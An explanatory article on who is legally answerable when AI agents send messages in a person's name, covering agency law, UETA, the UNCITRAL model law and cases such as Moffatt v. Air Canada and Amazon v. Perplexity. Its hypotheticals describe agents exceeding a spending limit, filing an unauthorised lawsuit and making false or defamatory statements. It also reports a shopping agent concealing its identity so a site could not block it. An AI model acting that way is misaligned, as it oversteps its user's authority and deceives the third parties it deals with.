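# Who is answerable when an AI agent communicates with third parties in a person's name

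## What does it mean for an AI agent to communicate in a person's name?

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that carries out a task in several steps with limited human direction. Many agents can now write to other people, fill in their forms and telephone them in the name of the person who started the agent, the *user*. The *recipient* is the court, client, employer or business that the agent contacts. The *developer* is the company that builds the model or the agent product. Sometimes there is also a *deployer*, a business or professional that uses an agent in its dealings with others. When a message is false or costs somebody money, one or more of these parties may have to answer for it. Judges and legislators wrote most of the rules on this subject with human go-betweens in mind.

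### What agents can send

Email is the most ordinary case. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let Claude send Gmail messages as well as draft them, as TechRadar reported in *'I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply'*. Meta's agent, Muse, also sends email, books trips and makes purchases, according to Lacsina's *Meta's new AI can read your emails, spend your money*.

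Browser access lets an agent communicate in a person's name in many more settings, because so much official business now runs through web forms. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* describes an agent that works inside the user's Chrome browser and can access every site where the user is signed in. With permission, it can log in using saved passwords. It may also pass the user's name, contact details and files to the sites it visits. An agent with such access could in principle complete a job application or a court filing as easily as a restaurant booking.

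An AI agent can also make phone calls for a person. Google renamed Gemini Spark "Tasks" in October 2026 and added calls to businesses a month later (Steele, 2026, *Gemini can now handle task requests for free*). It made the basic feature free in six countries, according to the company's announcement, Woodward's *Put Gemini to work for you* (2026). *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises Woodward's own example. He asked for an early Friday service appointment for the family car. Gemini called the two nearest dealerships at once, waited on hold, booked a slot and put it in his calendar, all in under five minutes. It told the dealership at the start of the call that it was an AI.

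On the phone call, Gemini spoke for Woodward, and the dealership knew it. But an email from the user's own Gmail account appears to come from the user, with nothing in the address to suggest that anyone else was involved. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper submitted anonymously to the AI conference ICLR 2026, similarly says that a coding tool that updates its user's blog "ghosts under" the user's name. It also notes that agents issue confirmations, place holds and make representations, and that recipients come to rely on them.

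### Three degrees of delegation

For answerability, a good deal depends on whether the user saw the words before the recipient did.

At the lowest degree of delegation, the agent drafts a message and the user reads and sends it. Claude works roughly this way in Gmail by default. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* says that Claude asks for approval before it sends, answers or forwards each message. Google also designed Gemini to ask for confirmation before it sends a communication or submits a web form. But a user can approve a message without reading it. Someone who taps "approve" forty times a day may well stop looking, and her messages then go out unread, as they would if she had switched the prompts off.

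At the middle degree, the agent works under standing instructions. The user says once what should happen, and the agent later sends messages without anyone reviewing each one. In Claude's Auto mode, email can go out without a prompt unless an automated check flags the action as risky or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. It may also pass a polite email containing a wrong figure, because it checks for risk rather than accuracy. Google offers "schedules", which start a task at a set time or after an event such as a flight delay. Some of these tasks still wait for the user's confirmation, but Google cautions that a user who is offline when a schedule runs may be unable to stop a mistake.

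At the highest degree, the agent conducts a live exchange, by voice or in a chat window, so the user can approve at most a plan, not a finished draft. CALL-E, a calling service from the Singapore company AI Rudder, works this way, according to the company's press release, Media OutReach Newswire's *CALL-E Lets AI Agents in ChatGPT, Muse and OpenClaw Make Real Phone Calls* (2026). The user agrees to the errand before the call, and what the agent says then depends on the other side's replies. The company is selling a solution to the problem the release describes, so its account calls for some skepticism, but its example is useful. A restaurant host says "Tuesday at… let me check", and the agent cuts in with "Great, Tuesday it is", accepting a time she never offered. The user approved moving a dinner, but nobody approved accepting that time.

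*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers a finer scale, with five roles for the user, from most to least involved: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. The Gmail settings support this view, since changing one can move the same model from supervised to unsupervised sending. But the scale measures the user's part in the whole task, so it is an imperfect guide to whether a human read a particular message. An approver, as summarized in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), need only step in when the agent meets an obstacle it cannot get past, so the agent could send a confidently worded false statement without the approver seeing it.

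On business plans, the user does not control this setting alone. The account owner decides whether staff may let Claude send without asking, and Anthropic's instructions to administrators include steps to block sending for everyone. So when an employee's agent sends an email that nobody has read, the employee and the account owner may both have allowed this. The recipient usually can't tell from the email how much was delegated to the agent.

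### The legal vocabulary

The legal meaning of "agent" is much older than software. A *legal agent* is a person or company that acts for another, called the *principal*, and has power to change the principal's legal position. *Introductory Concepts in the Law of Agency* (Kleinberger, 2011) reduces the relationship to mutual consent, formal or informal, that one side will act on the other's behalf and under the other's control. If a café owner asks her manager to order coffee beans, the owner is the principal and the manager is her legal agent.

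In the United States, the standard reference on agency law is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), a summary of the rules by a private body of judges, practitioners and scholars. It is not a statute, but courts rely on it. Its definition of agency requires both sides to assent, and several of its rules depend on what someone reasonably believed. This is one reason scholars dispute whether software can be a legal agent.

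*Actual authority* is the power to act that the principal has given. If the owner tells the manager to buy twenty kilos of beans, the manager has actual authority to buy twenty kilos. Actual authority also covers what the instruction implies. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of someone told to send a document by overnight mail, who may choose any reasonable courier if the principal hasn't named one. If the principal also set a limit of $100 and he spends $150, he has probably exceeded his authority and owes the principal the extra $50. In an example from a teaching text on Open Casebook, a person instructed to repair a car's brakes doesn't need separate permission to turn a socket wrench, but the instruction wouldn't allow him to open a research laboratory for new braking technology. Whether he may order parts is more debatable.

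*Apparent authority* is authority that a recipient reasonably infers from what the principal has said or done. For example, a café owner has always told a supplier to take orders from her manager. If she privately tells the manager to stop using that supplier, but he places another order and the unaware supplier delivers it, she would likely owe the price. The recipient's belief must be based on the principal's own words or conduct, so a stranger who merely says he manages the café has no apparent authority.

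*Ratification* means that the principal later accepts an act they had not authorised. For example, the manager leases an espresso machine without asking, and the owner finds out, keeps using it and pays the first bill.

*Vicarious liability* makes one person pay for a wrong that another committed. The usual case is an employer who must pay for a tort (a civil wrong, such as careless driving) that an employee commits in the course of the job. If the manager carelessly dents a parked car while delivering cakes, the owner must pay, even if she was careful herself. For this purpose, the American Law Institute treats any legal agent as an employee if the principal controls, or has the right to control, how the agent works, even if the agent is unpaid. *Negligence* is a person's own failure to take reasonable care, when that failure causes harm. For example, the owner is negligent if she sends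 the manager out in a van she knows has failing brakes and the brakes cause a crash.

A message sent in a person's name involves a third party by definition. An overview of agency law on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) divides the consequences of agency into inward-looking ones, which are the duties that the principal and legal agent owe each other, and outward-looking ones, which arise from dealings with third parties. Riedl and Desai argue that computer scientists have thought hard about getting software to do what its user wants and no more, but far less about loyalty or the third parties the software deals with.

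### Four questions in one

To ask who is "answerable" for a message is to ask four things at once, and the answers may name different people.

Lawyers use *attribution* to mean treating a statement or act as legally that of a particular person. When the café manager orders beans within his authority, the order is legally the owner's, and she owes the price even if she never saw the order. Who must compensate someone for a loss is a separate question, and so is who can be punished. If the manager was speeding when he hit the parked car, the owner pays for the dent, but he pays the speeding fine. Court sanctions on lawyers who file unchecked AI text are mainly a form of punishment, and a court can impose them even if the false citation misled nobody.

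The remaining question, who must explain the mistake and correct it, tends to get less attention. In *Blame My AI Agent* (2026), the technology writer M.G. Siegler predicts a new everyday excuse: "I'm sorry, my AI agent didn't flag this for me." He is writing about missed incoming mail, but people could just as easily use the excuse for outgoing mail. Even if it partly explains the mistake, the recipient still holds a false statement until somebody withdraws it. Under a related rule of agency law, the American Law Institute would hold a person liable if she knows that others wrongly believe a transaction is on her account and might act on that belief, but takes no reasonable steps to tell them the truth. She would be liable to those who justifiably relied on the belief to their detriment. A correction may also come too late to help. TechRadar quotes one user who was worried about the new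 Gmail feature: "Claude can apologize but not get your client back."

A human legal agent can himself be held answerable on each of these questions. The recipient can sue him, a court can fine him, and the principal can ask him to explain himself. Riedl and Desai point out that software faces no such penalties. The man who overspent on the courier owes $50, but an AI agent cannot pay, so the same $50 must fall on the user, the deployer, the developer or the recipient. *Agents Aren't Agents* notes that one company may train the model, another host it and a third wrap it in a product before the user types a request, and all of them shape what the recipient reads. This makes it hard even to decide who counts as the principal.

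### Dana's three messages

Dana, a hypothetical freelance accountant, connects an AI agent to her email and browser one Sunday evening. She gives it three standing instructions: apply for part-time jobs that suit her CV; chase unpaid invoices and "take the next step" if a client ignores the reminders; and answer clients' routine questions. The approval prompts keep interrupting her, so she turns them off. By Tuesday night the agent has sent three messages, none of which she has read.

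The first is a job application, which the agent submits through an employer's website. It states that Dana is a certified public accountant, but she is not. Her CV mentions a preparation course for the exam, but she never sat the exam.

The second goes to a small-claims court. A former client owes Dana $2,400 and has ignored two reminders, so the agent files a claim in her name. She has no lawyer, which makes her a *self-represented litigant*. The filing cites a nonexistent court decision on late payment. False content like this from an AI model is called a *hallucination*. The term covers both invented cases and real cases that are misdescribed.

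The third is an email to a current client, who had asked how his tax return was going. It promises him a refund of $3,800, but the correct figure is $1,300. He believes the email and puts down a nonrefundable deposit on a car.

All three messages carry Dana's name, but she wrote none of the false sentences. Is the claim to be a certified public accountant her statement, and can it be a lie if she did not know anyone had made it? Did "take the next step" authorise a lawsuit, or only a third reminder? The court may want to punish someone for the invented case, but turning off a prompt may not be conduct it can punish. The client wants his deposit back and might seek it from Dana or the company that built the agent, but either might reply that he should have waited for the return itself. Would any of the three recipients have acted differently if they had known that software wrote the message,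 and was anyone obliged to tell them?

On Thursday the employer, impressed by the qualification, invites Dana to an interview. She opens the application for the first time and sees the mistake. If she goes to the interview and says nothing about it, whose statement is it then?

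## Is a user bound by what the agent says?

A user is usually bound by what the agent says, because American statutes and a United Nations model law generally treat an AI agent's message as coming from the person who put the agent to work. The claim that Dana is a certified public accountant was therefore probably her statement from the moment the agent submitted it. If she goes to the interview and says nothing, she also adopts the claim, knowing that it is false. That still doesn't make the submission on Tuesday night a lie, because lying requires knowing the truth, and attributing the agent's words to Dana doesn't mean she knew about them.

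Attribution gets harder when the agent does something that the user forbade or could not have foreseen.

### Why software is not a legal agent

The American Law Institute's definition of agency requires the agent's consent, which software cannot give. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) cite this as one reason not to equate AI agents with human agents. The definition also makes the relationship *fiduciary*, meaning the legal agent must put the principal's interests ahead of their own.

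The Institute also addressed computer programs directly in a 2006 comment to its Restatement, classing them as instruments of the people who use them. If a program malfunctions, the legal consequences for its user are the same as with any other instrument, even if neither the user nor the designer foresaw the malfunction. The comment describes the position "at present", so the Institute left itself some room to reconsider.

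Someone who hires a human go-between can sometimes escape a deal by proving that the go-between exceeded his authority. If software is only an instrument, it has no authority to exceed, so its user, oddly, loses that defence. For example, a café owner whose till prints the wrong price can't argue that she never authorised the till to print it.

### The American statutes

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, is a model statute for American states. Every state except New York has adopted it, as the law firm Proskauer notes in *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. UETA uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that can start an action or respond to a message without a human reviewing it at the time, a description that fits Dana's agent well.

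Under section 14 of the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (2000), two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". A person can also form a contract with the other side's electronic agent, for example by clicking a button that she knows will complete a purchase. Under a further clause, which appears in PocketLaw's *Automated transaction*, the law that would otherwise govern the contract determines its terms.

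So Dana can't escape a contract just because no human agreed to it. Section 9 determines whether the contract is hers. It attributes an electronic record to a person if the record was that person's act, and the drafters' comments count the actions of Dana's electronic agent as her own because the agent is her tool. In 1999, the drafters foresaw that artificial intelligence might produce programs that act autonomously, and they left the courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent if it did.

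Congress passed a similar rule in 2000 as part of the E-SIGN Act. Under that rule, a contract doesn't lose its force solely because an electronic agent helped make it, as long as what the agent did is "legally attributable" to whoever would be bound. But Congress never defined "attributable", as the software vendor TinyFish points out, so a court has to look to state law.

UETA gives users of AI agents little help with mistakes. Section 10 protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with another person's electronic agent. She can undo the transaction if the system gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error, and if she reports it promptly, deals properly with anything she received and has taken no benefit from it. A customer who types 11 instead of 1 into a shop's ordering bot may therefore be able to cancel. If the customer's own agent orders 11, she doesn't have this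 protection and must rely on the general law of mistake.

### The United Nations model law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) has written more detailed rules on unexpected output. It adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and published it with a long guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). The text has no force until a country enacts it. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a Commonwealth project to make adoption easier.

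Under article 7, the parties can agree how to attribute what an automated system does, for instance by both accepting a trading platform's rules. If they haven't agreed, the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", who need not know about each step the system takes. To identify the user, UNCITRAL suggests considering factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its operation and who benefited from the action. If Dana's agent buys something on her instructions, these factors mostly point to Dana, even though another company runs the model. She can't avoid attribution solely because the result surprised her.

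UNCITRAL separates attribution from liability. Article 7 identifies the person to whom an action is attributed, and other law determines her liability. The drafters also considered a rule for inferring what a user intends or knows when a machine acts for her, perhaps from the system's design and the circumstances in which she started it. They dropped the idea and left the matter to judges.

Under article 8, the recipient may not rely on an agent's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the recipient knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. Suppose an agent orders 10,000 boxes of printer paper for a one-person office that normally buys two a month. The supplier should suspect an error and could not hold the user to the order. If the agent orders four boxes, the supplier would have no reason to suspect one, and the order stands. Countries can leave article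 8 out when they enact the rest. Some participants in the drafting thought it unnecessary, and possibly harmful, because national laws already have their own rules on mistake.

The article covers programming errors, outside interference and the ordinary unpredictability of AI, but it offers no general excuse. Under article 10, using an automated system does not by itself excuse a party who breaks a legal rule, unless the law provides otherwise.

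### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known case concerns a false statement rather than a disputed contract. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a passenger who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back, then applied for the discount. The airline refused, although an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

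Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. He considered the chatbot just part of the airline's website, and the airline responsible for everything on that website.

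Rivers decided the case as one of *negligent misrepresentation*, which means a careless false statement that someone reasonably relies on and that causes a loss. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and he saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. He seems to have miscalculated the damages. The two tickets cost $1,640.36 together, but he used a total of $1,630.36, so Moffatt probably got $10 too little.

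The damages roughly equaled the discount the chatbot had described, so the careless statement cost Air Canada about as much as a binding promise would have.

Lawyers often cite the decision, but it may not justify that much reliance. In a message to a legal mailing list, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) cautioned that the decision was low-level and "only rather superficially analyzed". Air Canada never explained its main argument, and it relied on contract terms without producing them. That main argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a human employee, since employers commonly answer for what their staff tell customers. Rivers therefore did not need to decide a chatbot's status in agency law.

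### The promise in Hangzhou

A Chinese court reached the opposite result in December 2025. A user named Liang had asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, it repeated that the campus existed and added, "If the generated content is incorrect, I will compensate you 100,000 yuan" (translated in City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000. Court says it doesn't have to pay*). It also suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, and he did, asking for 9,999 yuan.

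The court held that the promise did not bind the company, for four reasons that the Chinese newspaper 浙江法治报 sets out in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026):

- An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot be the company's messenger, agent or representative.
- The company had not used the model as a tool to set or convey an intention of its own.
- Ordinary social attitudes and trading habits gave Liang no good reason to rely on a randomly generated promise.
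- Nothing showed that the company had ever indicated a willingness to be bound by the model's output.

Liang's claim about the false information failed too. The company had displayed prominent warnings and used the industry's normal methods of improving accuracy, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026). Liang also failed to prove any loss. Neither side appealed, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*.

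Rivers and the Hangzhou court both refused to treat a chatbot as a legal person. Rivers reasoned from this that the chatbot's words were Air Canada's, while the Hangzhou court concluded that no one had made a promise. The facts explain much of the difference. Air Canada's chatbot gave information about the airline's own fares to a customer who was about to buy a ticket. The chatbot Liang used produced text on any subject, and the 100,000 yuan had nothing to do with anything the company sold.

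The Hangzhou ruling gives little reassurance to someone who sends an AI agent to negotiate. Unlike the Chinese company, she is using software to convey her own intentions. If the message comes from her own email account, the recipient may also not know that software wrote it, and so have no reason for the doubts that the court expected Liang to have. However, both decisions involved a company's chatbot talking to the company's own customer, not an agent writing to a stranger in somebody's name.

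### The scholarly debate

The rules so far mostly treat an AI agent as a tool and make whoever uses it answerable for its output. This approach ignores the user's instructions. People set limits for AI agents because the agents, unlike a till, choose their own words and prices. A user who forbids something ends up with less protection than if a human agent had disobeyed her. In the approach's defence, she picked the agent and its settings and would have kept the gains from a good bargain, while the recipient chose none of this and cannot see her instructions. UNCITRAL starts from much the same principle, that a business using an automated system bears the risk of its output, and softens it only with article 8.

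Desai and Riedl would use agency law as an analogy, treating it as a list of problems for engineers to solve, such as keeping an agent within its authority and telling third parties whom it acts for. Their confidence in this approach comes largely from APIs, the interfaces programs use to make requests of each other. A purchase through a shop's API requires an identity, a means of payment and the shop's cooperation. Amazon has sued Perplexity for letting a shopping agent into Amazon's store without permission. If an agent tries to spend more than its user's credit limit, the purchase fails.

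But a price cap in Dana's instructions is not a credit limit, and an email doesn't pass through any such checkpoint. In their earlier paper, Riedl and Desai accept that an agent can negotiate and make promises before it reaches an API. They propose training agents to disclose that they are AI and whom they represent. A recipient who knows this can at least ask about limits. If he doesn't, someone still has to bear any loss, and the analogy alone doesn't determine who.

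The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin start from a different problem, which is that liability often depends on intent and an AI agent has none. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), they propose that courts use objective standards. A court would compare conduct with what a reasonable person would do, or presume that a program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions, and then hold the people who use it responsible. Nobody could lower the standard of care by replacing a human with software. In the case of Dana's job application, the court could ask whether a careful applicant would have let an unsupervised agent describe her qualifications. It would not have to find out what anyone meant by "certified public accountant".

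Desai and Riedl object that talk of negligent or intending software encourages people to see it as a person, and perhaps one day to use it as a shield against liability. Air Canada's argument came close to doing so. Desai and Riedl also acknowledge that Ayres and Balkin end by asking which humans should be responsible, so the disagreement is partly about wording. Foreseeability may be the bigger problem. Everyone knows that AI agents sometimes make things up, so almost any falsehood is foreseeable as a general risk, even though hardly any specific falsehood can be predicted. Negligence law usually asks only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, which is a workable test but a strict one for users.

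*Agents Aren't Agents* is more doubtful about comparing AI agents to legal agents. A human legal agent owes undivided loyalty to the principal, but an AI agent also operates under instructions from the companies that train, host and package it, and some of those instructions override the user's. The paper concludes that only the provider could be the legal agent, with full responsibility for what its software does. This wouldn't release the user, because she would be the provider's principal and its authorised acts would bind her. She would, however, be able to claim against the provider afterwards.

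Even that claim may be worth little. The paper warns that providers can reduce their duties through terms of service that users have no real power to negotiate. They can also ask for the user's approval afterwards and so present a harmful outcome as her own decision. These are good reasons to examine the contract between user and provider more closely, but weaker reasons to deny the recipient a claim against the user, because he can hardly work out which of several companies shaped the email he received. The paper itself finds no agency relationship where software writes under the user's own name, so for an ordinary email from Dana's account, the agent is again treated as a tool.

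### A $500 limit and a $700 deal

Suppose Dana tells her agent to buy a used laptop for at most $500. The agent uses her email account to write to Marco, who runs a repair shop, and after a few messages it accepts his price of $700. Marco could sell the laptop to someone else for $600. Nobody has paid or delivered anything yet.

If the agent were human, it would have lacked *actual authority* for the deal, because no reasonable person could read Dana's $500 limit as permission to spend $700. On this ground alone, the deal would not bind her. Marco could still claim his lost $100 from the human agent. As Riedl and Desai explain, someone who acts for another implicitly guarantees that he has the authority to do so, and a third party can sue him if he doesn't. Marco can't sue software, so if Dana is not bound, he bears the loss himself unless he has a claim against the developer.

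*Apparent authority* depends on what Dana has led Marco to believe. Suppose she had told him, "My AI assistant is handling this, so just settle the price with it." Marco could then reasonably think the agent had power to agree to $700, and a limit he never saw would not protect her. If she had instead copied him on the instruction, he would know about the $500 limit and would need to check with her before relying on anything higher. Technical proof of the agent's authority could also inform him of the limit.

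In the more likely version, Marco sees only emails signed "Dana". He has no beliefs about an agent's authority because he doesn't know there is an agent, so ordinary contract law fits better here than agency law. Courts generally judge agreement by what a reasonable person would understand from the words, and a reasonable person would take a message from Dana's account accepting $700 as her acceptance. She is probably bound, and section 9 of UETA and article 7 of the Model Law support the same conclusion.

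If she refuses to go ahead, Marco can sell the laptop to someone else for $600 and claim the $100 difference from her, plus any reasonable costs of the second sale, so she may pay less than $700.

*Ratification* matters if the deal did not bind Dana at first. If she learns the price, takes delivery and uses the laptop for a month, she has accepted the deal and owes $700. She can't keep the laptop and insist on paying $500, because ratification covers the whole transaction or none of it. She must also know the important facts, so using the laptop while she still believes it cost $500 would not normally be enough. If she writes to Marco to reject the deal as soon as she learns the price, she has not ratified it, but a prompt rejection can't undo a contract that already bound her.

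Dana might finally plead *mistake*. American contract law lets a party undo a contract because of her own mistake if it concerned a basic assumption, seriously upset the bargain, and was not a risk she bore. She must also show that enforcement would be unconscionable, or that the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it. Dana would struggle to meet these conditions. She overpaid by only $100 against the laptop's resale value, Marco had no reason to suspect anything, and a court might well find that she took the risk by letting the agent send emails she hadn't read. It might even find that she was not mistaken about any fact and had only predicted wrongly that the agent would obey. Article 8 would probably not help her either, since a price of $700 for a $600 laptop would not alert the seller to a problem.

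She would have a much better case if the price were $7,000. Marco would know that $7,000 for a $600 laptop was a mistake, and a court would be unlikely to let him profit from it.

If Dana had already paid the $700 by card, her bank might reverse the payment. Riedl and Desai count these reversals, called chargebacks, among the existing protections against agents that buy the wrong thing or pay too much. A chargeback returns Dana's money but doesn't cancel the contract. If the deal was binding and Marco still has the laptop, he can sue her for his $100.

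## Who pays when the message does harm: the user, the deployer or the developer?

The user, or the business that deployed the agent, usually pays when a message does harm. The developer seldom pays if the only harm is financial. The injured person normally has to prove more than that the message counts as the user's. Suppose Dana's client lost a $1,000 deposit on a car because he believed her agent's email about his tax refund. To recover it in a negligence claim, he must show that Dana was careless and that her carelessness caused the loss.

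### Carelessness

The client has a good case because Dana is his accountant, and professionals owe their clients reasonable care. A careful accountant would look at a refund figure before it went out, since reading a five-line email takes less than a minute and a wrong figure can cost a client thousands. Her best reply is that he was careless too, because he could have waited for the return itself. The California Legislature's bill analysis *AB 316* (2025) summarises the state's general rule, which excuses a careless person to the extent that the injured person brought the injury on himself. If the court put a quarter of the blame on him, she would owe $750.

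A stranger would find it harder to recover damages. American courts often refuse negligence damages for purely financial loss unless the two sides had a special relationship or the defendant supplied information for the other to rely on. The employer that invited Dana to an interview has lost a little staff time and would struggle to recover the cost. It would have a stronger case if she attended the interview and said nothing about the false qualification, because her silence could amount to fraud.

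A message can also defame someone by telling others something false that damages that person's reputation. Suppose the agent, while chasing the unpaid $2,400, falsely tells the former client's business partner that the client has a conviction for fraud. The client wouldn't have to prove that Dana meant to lie. In the United States, a private person generally has to prove at least negligence about whether the statement was true, and letting software send third parties messages about somebody's debts without reading them first looks negligent.

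If a human assistant had carelessly typed the wrong refund, vicarious liability would make Dana pay even if she had trained and supervised him well. This rule fits AI agents badly because software can't commit a wrong of its own. The client therefore has to show that Dana herself was at fault, for example in choosing the agent or turning off the prompts. A careful user may escape liability where a careful employer would not, which gives people an odd legal advantage for replacing a person with software. Ayres and Balkin's objective standard would remove most of that advantage.

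Vicarious liability still applies when an employee runs the agent. If a salesperson in a furniture shop lets an agent email customers without reading the emails first, the shop is liable for the salesperson's carelessness. A deployer can also be negligent itself, as Air Canada was over its chatbot. Vendors can sometimes be sued too. A federal court in California has let job applicants pursue claims against the software company Workday as an agent of the employers that used its screening tools.

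Sometimes a message does harm even though nobody was careless. Suppose Dana had limited the agent to confirming appointments and read its first fifty emails without finding a mistake, but the fifty-first promised a refund. A court might well decide that she took reasonable care. The client would then have to sue the developer or bear the loss himself.

### Laws against blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* (AB 316) has barred civil defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. In her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), the bill's author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, cited cases of AI coaxing children into self-harm. But the word "used" also covers a freelancer with an email agent.

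The section creates no new liability. The client must still prove negligence or some other wrong, and the defendant may still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame someone else. Dana could argue that the client would have bought the car anyway, that nobody could have foreseen this mistake, or that the developer sold her a faulty product.

The foreseeability argument, that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do, is hard to tell apart from the forbidden argument that the agent did it by itself. Judges could reasonably admit evidence that a particular kind of failure was unknown at the time and exclude the general complaint that AI is unpredictable. If they admit both, the section won't change much.

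Utah has a narrower rule. Under section 13-77-102, in the Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it is no defence that generative AI made the unlawful statement, did the unlawful act or helped bring about the violation. The section, which the legislature amended in 2026, applies only to statutes that the state's Division of Consumer Protection enforces. A shop accused of deceiving customers therefore can't blame its chatbot, but the section doesn't apply to an ordinary negligence or defamation suit, and the chapter leaves all other remedies unchanged.

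Utah's definition of generative AI covers systems that simulate conversation with a consumer and produce unscripted output "with limited or no human oversight". An agent that answers clients' emails without human review probably fits. The division can impose fines of up to $2,500 for each violation of the chapter, but the no-defence clause imposes no duty, so the penalty for a false statement would have to come from the consumer statute it violated.

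Neither state stops a developer from blaming the user instead of the AI, and Perplexity recently did that with success.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI startup Perplexity over a shopping agent. The agent, called the Assistant, is an optional feature of Perplexity's web browser, Comet. When a user asks for a product on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the browser, which runs on the user's computer, communicates directly with Amazon.

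Browsers identify themselves to websites with a line of text called a *user-agent string*. Perplexity chose not to use one that would reveal an active AI agent, so Amazon could not readily block the Assistant. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in its store, and it repeated this afterwards. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon first blocked the Assistant.

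Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and on a similar California statute. A district judge granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity in March 2026, after indicating that the case was close. On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026).

Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers directed the Assistant, so the Assistant's visits were Perplexity's visits. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address at checkout. Judge Milan Smith, writing for the court, found no earlier case that fitted well and began with the wording of the federal act, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation. He reasoned that "whoever" means a person, and that the Assistant is a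 tool. Access means entering a computer system, and on these facts the user entered Amazon's with the Assistant's help. Perplexity did not enter it merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

Smith also reasoned that the act is mainly a criminal statute, so courts resolve any real ambiguity in it against liability. If Perplexity's access had violated the act, its customers might have been guilty of helping, and he thought it unlikely that Congress meant to expose people to prosecution for shopping this way.

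The ruling thus protects users from a charge of assisting unauthorised access, but it does so by treating them as the ones who accessed the site. If a website forbids agents, the user is the obvious person to hold to that rule. Smith noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. He did not decide whether a user who ignored such terms would lack authorisation, because Amazon's claim had already failed on access. But he repeated earlier warnings against turning everyday computer use into a federal crime, so such a user seems more likely to face a closed account or a contract claim than a prosecution.

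A court could use the same reasoning to find that Dana sent her agent's emails, even though a company's servers chose the words. This would extend the decision a good deal. Smith wrote that the court was not establishing a new legal regime for AI agents, and he left open whether Perplexity could avoid liability elsewhere, "including tort claims". Under the hacking statute, the court had to decide whether Perplexity itself had entered Amazon's computers, but under tort law a court can make several people pay if they all contributed to a harmful message.

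The decision also depends on how Comet works. Smith did not address whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant closely enough that Perplexity itself would be entering Amazon's servers. An agent that browsed from the developer's own machines would raise that question. The appeal concerned only the injunction, so Amazon's hacking claims remain undecided, though they are unlikely to succeed on this record.

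### Defective software

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product without proof that anyone was careless. That would help a recipient who cannot find out why a model wrote what it did. In the United States, courts have disagreed about whether software is a product, and they usually leave purely financial losses to contract law.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product, including AI systems that run in the cloud. It covers products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The previous directive, from 1985, still applies to older products.

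Under the new directive, "manufacturer" includes both the developer and any company that presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its name or trademark on the product. A business that sells an agent under its own brand is therefore liable for it, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out. If the defect is in a model that another company supplied, the injured person can claim from both companies. Someone else's carelessness, such as a user turning off a prompt, should not reduce what the manufacturer owes the injured person, but the injured person's own carelessness can.

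The directive will help few people harmed by an agent's message. It covers death and personal injury, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Financial loss, breach of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability. The directive does not cover the client's $1,000 or a damaged reputation. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, so someone who became ill after an agent harassed her might have a claim. She would still need to show that the agent lacked the safety people are entitled to expect.

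The directive does not count information, such as the contents of media files and e-books, as a product. A developer could argue that a harmful email is also only information, and the injured person could reply that the harm came from the software that composed and sent it. The directive doesn't settle this question, and I expect courts to be asked it early.

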